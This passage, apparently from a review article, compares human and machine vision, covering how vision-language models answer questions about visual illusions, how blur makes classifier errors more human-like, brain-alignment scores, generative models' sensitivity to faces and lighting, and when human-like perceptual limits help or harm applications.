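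1. A false fact, that the line which should look shorter is really slightly longer, followed by the question which line looks longer.
2. A neutral question: which line looks longer?
3. The same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances.
4. A question about the physical fact: which line is actually longer?
5. A statement that the figure is an illusion, then the question how it looks.
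6. The same, with the kind of illusion.
7. The same, with its name.
8. The truth, that the lines are equal, then the question which one looks longer even so.

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on these, each with its thinking mode off and on. With three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, the tests produced 460,800 answers.

Counting illusion answers would not be enough, because a model might prefer the word "top" or recognise the figure by its general shape. For the 13 illusions with two possible sides, Watanabe therefore uses

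D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)],

pooled over normal and reversed images. A model that says "top" whatever the image is right about the illusion in one version and wrong in the other, so its D is 0.5. A D of 1 means that the answers always follow the inducers. For the 12 yes/no illusions, such as whether a figure contains a triangle, the measure is Δ, the share of illusion answers to normal and reversed images minus their share on control images. A model that answers from the shape of the figure gives the same answer to all three, and its Δ is 0.

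The models rarely gave the illusion answer when asked for the physical fact. Sonnet did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and Haiku in 3% with thinking and 13% without. When asked how the figure looked, they went back to the illusion answer, and telling them that it was an illusion made no difference. Sonnet with thinking still gave the illusion answer 87% of the time after being told that the lines were equal. When it named a side, it chose the one that the inducers favour in 85% of cases (95% interval 74 to 96%), and in every case for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. Haiku without thinking chose that side 55% of the time, which is near chance.

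By Watanabe's criterion, Sonnet responded to the image for 16 of the 25 illusions with thinking and 13 without, and Haiku for 14 with thinking and 6 without. The criterion is met if the 95% interval for D lies above 0.5 and at least a tenth of the answers name a side, or if the interval for Δ lies above 0. Sonnet still reported the illusion when given the false fact, although on control images it mostly repeated what the instruction stated.

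The table compares the four yes/no figures that failed the control test completely with two that passed. The second-to-last column averages both models, with and without thinking, on the neutral question. The last column is for Sonnet with thinking, after the instruction that states the truth.

| Figure | What people report | Illusion answers to control images | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hering lines | Straight lines look bowed | 0% | 0.89 |
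| Munker-White pattern | Identical colours look different | 0% | 1.00 |
| Kanizsa triangle | Three notched discs suggest a triangle | 94% | −0.21 |
| Fraser spiral | Circles look like a spiral | 99% | 0.00 |
| Pinna-Brelstaff rings | Rings seem to rotate | 98% | 0.00 |
| Ouchi pattern | A patterned disc seems to drift | 100% | 0.00 |

The notches in the Kanizsa control were turned outwards, which left no triangle to see, but the models still reported one. The Pinna-Brelstaff rings are an especially clear case because people see them rotate as they move their heads towards or away from the page, and a model that receives one still image has no head movement.

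The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, gave a mixed result. The models reported rotation in its control in 92 to 100% of cases, though people do not see the control move. On the real figure, Sonnet with thinking gave the direction predicted by the order of light and dark in 99% of its answers to the neutral question, while Haiku gave the same direction whatever the order. So Sonnet appears to have relied on memory that such figures move, then used the image to determine the direction.

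That combination may also explain the 16 successes. A model that has learned the rule "the line with outward fins looks longer" needs only to find the outward fins. Its answers will follow the fins on new and reversed drawings, even if neither line looks longer to it. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its typical answer first. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot distinguish an illusion like the human one from knowledge of how people describe such figures. The data do show that Sonnet's answers depend on the details of the image, and not only on recognising a famous picture.

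### Why the two studies seem to disagree

VI-Probe found models that ignored the image, while Watanabe found models that followed it. Much of this difference comes from how the questions were worded. VI-Probe asks what is physically true of the figure, while seven of Watanabe's eight instructions ask how it looks. As with the noise patches, changing the wording can reverse the answer.

The images also differ. VI-Probe's altered figures have a real difference between the targets, whereas Watanabe's reversed figures move the inducers and leave the targets equal. Watanabe's only real differences, of 10%, were in control images without inducers, where three of the four settings picked the larger side at least 99% of the time. The targets were equal in every illusion image that compared two of them, so a model that had memorised "they are really the same" would always be right when asked for the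 physical fact. The near absence of illusion answers to that question is therefore weak evidence that the models examined the lines. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on VI-Probe's original figures and failed only when the memorised answer was wrong.

The scores also measure different things. Reporting the illusion lowers a model's VI-Probe score on the originals, which is based on correct answers, but raises D and Δ, which measure how far the answers follow the inducers.

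The two studies also used different generations of models. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4-series models and others released in 2025, while Watanabe tested two Claude models in October 2026. Sonnet 5.5 may well notice real differences inside famous figures better than Sonnet 4.5, which was right on 26% of VI-Probe's altered illusions. Watanabe's experiment could not test this, because none of its images combines inducers with a real difference.

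### Measuring the size of an illusion

Watanabe collected no human data and took the direction of each illusion from the literature. This matters most where a model shows no illusion. Sonnet's answers to the Ponzo figure, which has two equal bars between converging lines, showed no consistent direction. Sonnet may differ from people, or the drawing may be too weak to produce the illusion in people. Shinozaki and colleagues tested their own Ponzo figure on people, found that only 28.9% saw the bars as unequal, and dropped it from their set.

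Psychophysicists usually measure an illusion by cancelling it. They lengthen the line that looks shorter until the observer says the two match, and the extra length is the size of the illusion. Suppose people need an extra 10% for a particular Müller-Lyer figure, and 5% when the fins are half as long. A model with a similar illusion should answer "same" at about 10% for the first figure and 5% for the second. A model that has only learned which line is supposed to look longer would not be expected to change its answer at those points. It might never change it, or change it as soon as it detects any real difference.

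The materials for this test already exist. *Vision Language Models are Biased (2025)* generates illusions and varies the strength of the inducers and the real difference separately. Watanabe's published code draws each figure from settings such as fin length and angle, so an experimenter could add a real difference to the illusion images and show the same set to people and models.

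## What does agreement with human data prove, and is it useful?

Different processes can produce the same responses, so even a model whose Müller-Lyer illusion was exactly as large as the human one might produce it differently. The rotating snakes illusion, a still picture in which people report motion, is an example. A network that Watanabe and colleagues trained on video in 2018 also predicted motion in it. But people need small eye movements or blinks to see the motion, and the network simulates neither, so Funke and colleagues conclude that its mechanism must be different.

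A match with human data is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence when few other kinds of system could produce it. Matching the hue-cancellation curves is weak evidence because even a network that copies its input reproduces them.

High accuracy on a task that people solve in a known way raises the same problem. Funke and colleagues tested how well people and a retrained ResNet-50, a standard object-recognition network, could tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting lines. People are thought to do this by joining the line segments into a whole. The network was right on 99.95% of images and people on 88.39%, but the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or colour.

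BagNet-33, a network that processes only squares of 33 by 33 pixels, reached nearly 90%, although such a square is too small to show whether an outline closes. It used an accidental clue in the images. The distracting lines had only segments at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a loose end usually meant an open outline. ResNet-50 also succeeded when the distracting lines had short segments, so it probably relied on something else.

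### Imagen's human-like errors

In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos used Imagen, a Google system that generates pictures from text, to classify objects and found that its errors were more like people's than those of any earlier model. Imagen had learned to generate images by removing noise from them, whereas most classifiers learn only to tell categories apart. Jaini and colleagues suggested that the generative training or the noise might explain the similarity. This bears on theories of human vision, because some scientists think that the brain also recognises objects using an internal model of the world.

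Wolff and colleagues pointed to a simpler difference, which is that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels and so removes fine detail. The people in the comparison saw photographs 3 degrees wide. At that size, 64 pixels cannot show stripes finer than about 11 cycles per degree.

Wolff and colleagues tested whether losing detail was enough to explain the result by blurring the images given to an ordinary classifier, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, or shrinking and re-enlarging them. The images came from model-vs-human, a benchmark of objects in 16 categories with 17 kinds of alteration, such as added noise. People had seen each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern to limit further processing. In the table, shape bias is how often an observer goes by shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency is the chance-corrected measure of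 shared errors.

| Observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images raised the classifier's error consistency above Imagen's and closed most of the gap in shape bias. Blurring raised error consistency further and helped almost all the other models.

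Blurring lowered accuracy, but lower accuracy alone would not have made the errors more human-like. A rough check treats the benchmark as a single set of images and compares the model with one average person. If the model's extra errors had fallen at random on images it used to get right, error consistency would have dropped to about 0.24. It rose to 0.37 instead, so about two thirds of the extra errors must have fallen on images that the person also got wrong, compared with about a fifth by chance.

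Losing fine detail is therefore enough to produce errors like Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen without the shrinking, so its generative training may also contribute.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks of the same design on the same data and varied only the training goal. They used eleven settings, from purely discriminative (telling categories apart) to purely generative (modelling what images look like). On all six comparisons with people, a mixture of the two goals came closest. The best share of generative training ranged from about 0.3, for finding the parts of an image that people use to recognise an object, to 0.8, for matching how people's answers split on ambiguous pictures.

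The training goal therefore makes a difference, but the mixtures' six wins out of six are less striking than they sound. Nine of the eleven settings are mixtures, so six winners chosen at random would all be mixtures with probability (9/11)⁶, or 0.30. The steady improvement in error consistency towards the middle of the range is better evidence. Even the best mixtures had lower error consistency than Imagen.

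### Does the blur imitate the eye?

Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring helps because it imitates human vision during a brief glimpse. Their best blur halves the contrast of patterns at about 6 cycles per degree and hardly changes coarse ones. Human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, which they calculated from Kelly's data, has a similar shape. Using this sensitivity curve as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as with the best blur.

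That result is stronger evidence than the similarity of the two curves. When Wolff and colleagues compared the curves, they weighted each frequency f by 1/f² because natural images contain mostly coarse patterns. Two thirds of the weight therefore falls below 1 cpd and 90% below 3 cpd, so the fine patterns that the blur removes have little effect on the measured similarity. They report that other weightings led to the same conclusion.

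Contrast constancy is another problem for this explanation. Much of the detail in a photograph is clearly visible, so a filter based on the contrast sensitivity function could remove detail that people see. However, constancy was measured in matching tasks without time pressure, and it may not hold for a 200-millisecond glimpse.

If the explanation is right, the best blur should depend on viewing time. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing because people then move their eyes and make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors come from lapses of attention. Shorter glimpses would avoid these problems, and the best blur for them should be stronger.

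Image preparation can also change a score unintentionally. Brain-Score uses the same photographs but surrounds them with grey to fill 8 degrees. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3-degree photograph is only 84 pixels wide, so it loses fine detail. Wolff and colleagues note that error consistency on Brain-Score differs from that on the original benchmark for this reason.

### Mismatches caused by the test

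Unequal conditions can also make a model look less human than it is. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues (not the Ullman who tested look-alike illusions) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. On average, the last step lowered the share of people who recognised the object by 71 percentage points, but it lowered recognition by computer vision programs by only 14 points. The researchers concluded that people use features the programs lack.

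But people's answers had determined which crops were used. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33 choosing the crops, and its probability for the correct object fell by 0.99 at the last step. The search stops where the probability drops below one half, so some fall was inevitable, but it did not have to be so steep. People and the network both stop recognising small crops abruptly, but they do so on different crops.

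A mismatch can also mislead researchers about which mechanism a model is missing. In 2018 Kim and colleagues found that networks of up to six layers struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same. They inferred that feedback connections like those in the brain are probably important for such tasks. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, and it did well on these tasks with 28,000 training images instead of the million that Kim and colleagues had used.

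Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does in a particular situation. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor motor control hides that expectation.

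Some differences remain under fairer conditions. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees and humans differ in competence.

Firestone recommends imposing human limits on machines, imposing machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each. Wolff and colleagues imposed a human limit when they blurred a classifier's images. An experimenter could impose a machine's limit on people by making them choose from the machine's fixed list of labels. Cai and colleagues adapted the task when they gave encoders floating-point images to avoid 8-bit rounding.

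Answering in words puts further demands on a model. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a study by Hu and Frank in which extra task demands hid what models could do. A vision-language model asked whether it sees a pattern must also interpret the question and choose a word, so a poor sensitivity curve from its answers does not prove that its image encoder misses the pattern.

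A model's defenders can also misuse the distinction, because they can always blame the test. A tester can guard against this by naming the suspected obstacle in advance, removing it and accepting the mismatch if it remains. Cai and colleagues removed the rounding from faint grey patterns, and most encoders still scored poorly. The next obstacle to remove is the small size of the images.

### Faces, shadows and reflections

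A model that agrees with people on one measurement may disagree on another. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 open image and video generators on faces and lighting. The face test used the Thatcher illusion, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. For the lighting test, Fukiage rendered objects on a floor and mirrored parts of the scene so that shadows, reflections or shading no longer fitted. People rated how natural each picture looked.

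The generators gave no ratings, so Fukiage added noise to each picture and measured the generator's error on its own training task, which for many generators is to predict the added noise. The score was the error for the altered picture minus the error for the original, so a higher score means the alteration made the picture less like what the generator had learned. The error alone hardly tracked people's ratings, because it depends heavily on the picture's complexity.

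The next table shows how strongly these scores correlated with the drop in people's ratings. The last row gives the correlation after removing the average differences between conditions, such as upright and upside-down faces.

| Correlation with people | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 generators | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Median, differences between conditions removed | 0.41 | 0.27 |

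The generators agreed with people much better on faces than on lighting, but much of the agreement on faces came from the large difference between upright and upside-down faces. Within a single condition, the generators were only moderately good at predicting which alterations people would find worse.

Results also varied within the lighting test. Like people, the leading generators reacted to a misplaced teapot shadow but much less to the shadow of an object without a clear direction. People strongly disliked reflections of slightly the wrong colour, but the generators reacted only weakly.

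Larger generators were more sensitive to faulty reflections, but their scores were no closer to people's ratings. For shadows, the more sensitive generators agreed better with people, with a correlation of 0.81 across the generators. For reflections, the correlation was −0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to 0.36, so there may be no relationship. A model that becomes better at detecting errors has therefore not necessarily become more human-like.

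### Brain scores that barely separate models

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in comparisons with brain activity. It used brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos and compared each visual region with 47 image and video models. A model counted as tied with the best one if its average score lay within the best model's 95% interval, and most regions had several tied models. The highest-scoring models included V-JEPA 2, which learned from video; CLIP, which learned from captions; and VGGT, which learned to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions.

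With only ten people, the intervals may be wide, so some ties could reflect the small sample. One of the two measures had also reached its ceiling. When Höfling and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity, the best models predicted it at least as well as another person's brain did.

They therefore added a stricter test, first measuring how well one region of a person's brain matches every visual region in other people's brains. This gives each region a profile that is very similar from person to person, and a model of the region should have the same profile. For example, a good model of V1 should not predict later regions as well as it predicts V1, because those regions respond to more complex features.

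No model reproduced the profiles as well as another person's brain did. The test left far fewer candidate models for most regions, and it ruled out the V-JEPA models for most of them. Höfling and colleagues argue that a high prediction score supports the claim that a model can predict brain activity, but not that it works like the brain.

### Do human-like encoders classify better?

Cai and colleagues tested whether their human-likeness scores correlated with classification performance in DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the three model families for which they had data. The correlations for masking and contrast matching were between 0.55 and 0.8 in absolute value, so one measure accounts for 30% to 64% of the variation in the other. The correlation was weaker for detecting faint patterns.

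They write that good agreement with human data on masking or matching can improve a model's performance, but acknowledge that their approach cannot establish causes. They also say in their main article that the scores appear unrelated to performance on higher-level tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the later correlations.

Differences between the families could produce such correlations without any direct link between masking and classification. Every DINOv2 model scores above 0.72 on masking by a grating, and every original DINO model scores below 0.55. DINOv2 also learned from about 100 times as many images, which could have improved both its masking score and its classification. A correlation within each family would be better evidence. An experiment would be stronger still. An experimenter could train the same network twice on the same images, once with an added penalty for masking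 that differs from human masking, and compare the accuracy of the two versions.

For error consistency, the two goals partly conflict. A model that is always right has an error consistency of zero, because it agrees with a person exactly as often as chance predicts. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest error consistency any set of answers could reach on their benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of only 0.67. This is above the human average of 0.43 because a model can agree with several people more than they agree with one another. Beyond that accuracy, this maximum falls as accuracy rises.

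### Where human limits help and where they do harm

Matching human limits is useful when a program has to predict what a person will see. Image compression, for example, saves space by storing fine patterns less precisely. If people cannot see errors below 1% contrast in a certain pattern, the program can round the pattern's strength in steps of 2%, because rounding is off by at most half a step. If it relied on a model whose threshold was five times too low, it would use steps of 0.4% and store about 2.3 extra bits (log₂ 5) per value. If the threshold was five times too high, the errors could reach 5% and be plainly visible.

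A display designer who wants to know whether people will notice a flaw in a screen also needs correct thresholds. The published scores for image encoders are not enough for either purpose because most are rank correlations, on which both faulty models in the compression example could score perfectly. An engineer would also have to show that the encoder improves on a metric built from human data. That is more likely for masking than for contrast detection, where no deep-learning metric came close to ColorVideoVDP.

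Agreement with people may also help in judging image generators. Fukiage compared how closely 11 image generators agree with people on lighting to their places in a ranking based on which generators' pictures people prefer. The rank correlation was 0.83 for lighting but only 0.19 for faces. The sample is small, and the result does not show that training for such agreement would produce better pictures.

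Factory inspection is different, because the system should detect a scratch with a contrast of 0.2% even if no inspector could see it. A program that looks for tumours in medical scans should also respond to a faint shadow that a doctor would miss. A model of human vision can still help by showing how much to raise the contrast of the displayed scan so that the doctor can check the finding.

The same human weakness can be acceptable in one program and harmful in another. People often overlook physically impossible shadows and reflections. An image generator that makes only such mistakes will still satisfy most viewers, but a program that detects forged photographs should notice them all. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model can reproduce human errors and biases, and that human likeness does not guarantee fairness, safety or robustness.

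A model that stands in for a human viewer must make the errors people make under the conditions of use. A classifier given blurred images might suit a test of whether drivers can recognise a road sign at a glance, but it would be a poor substitute for someone reading a map, who has time to look at the fine print.
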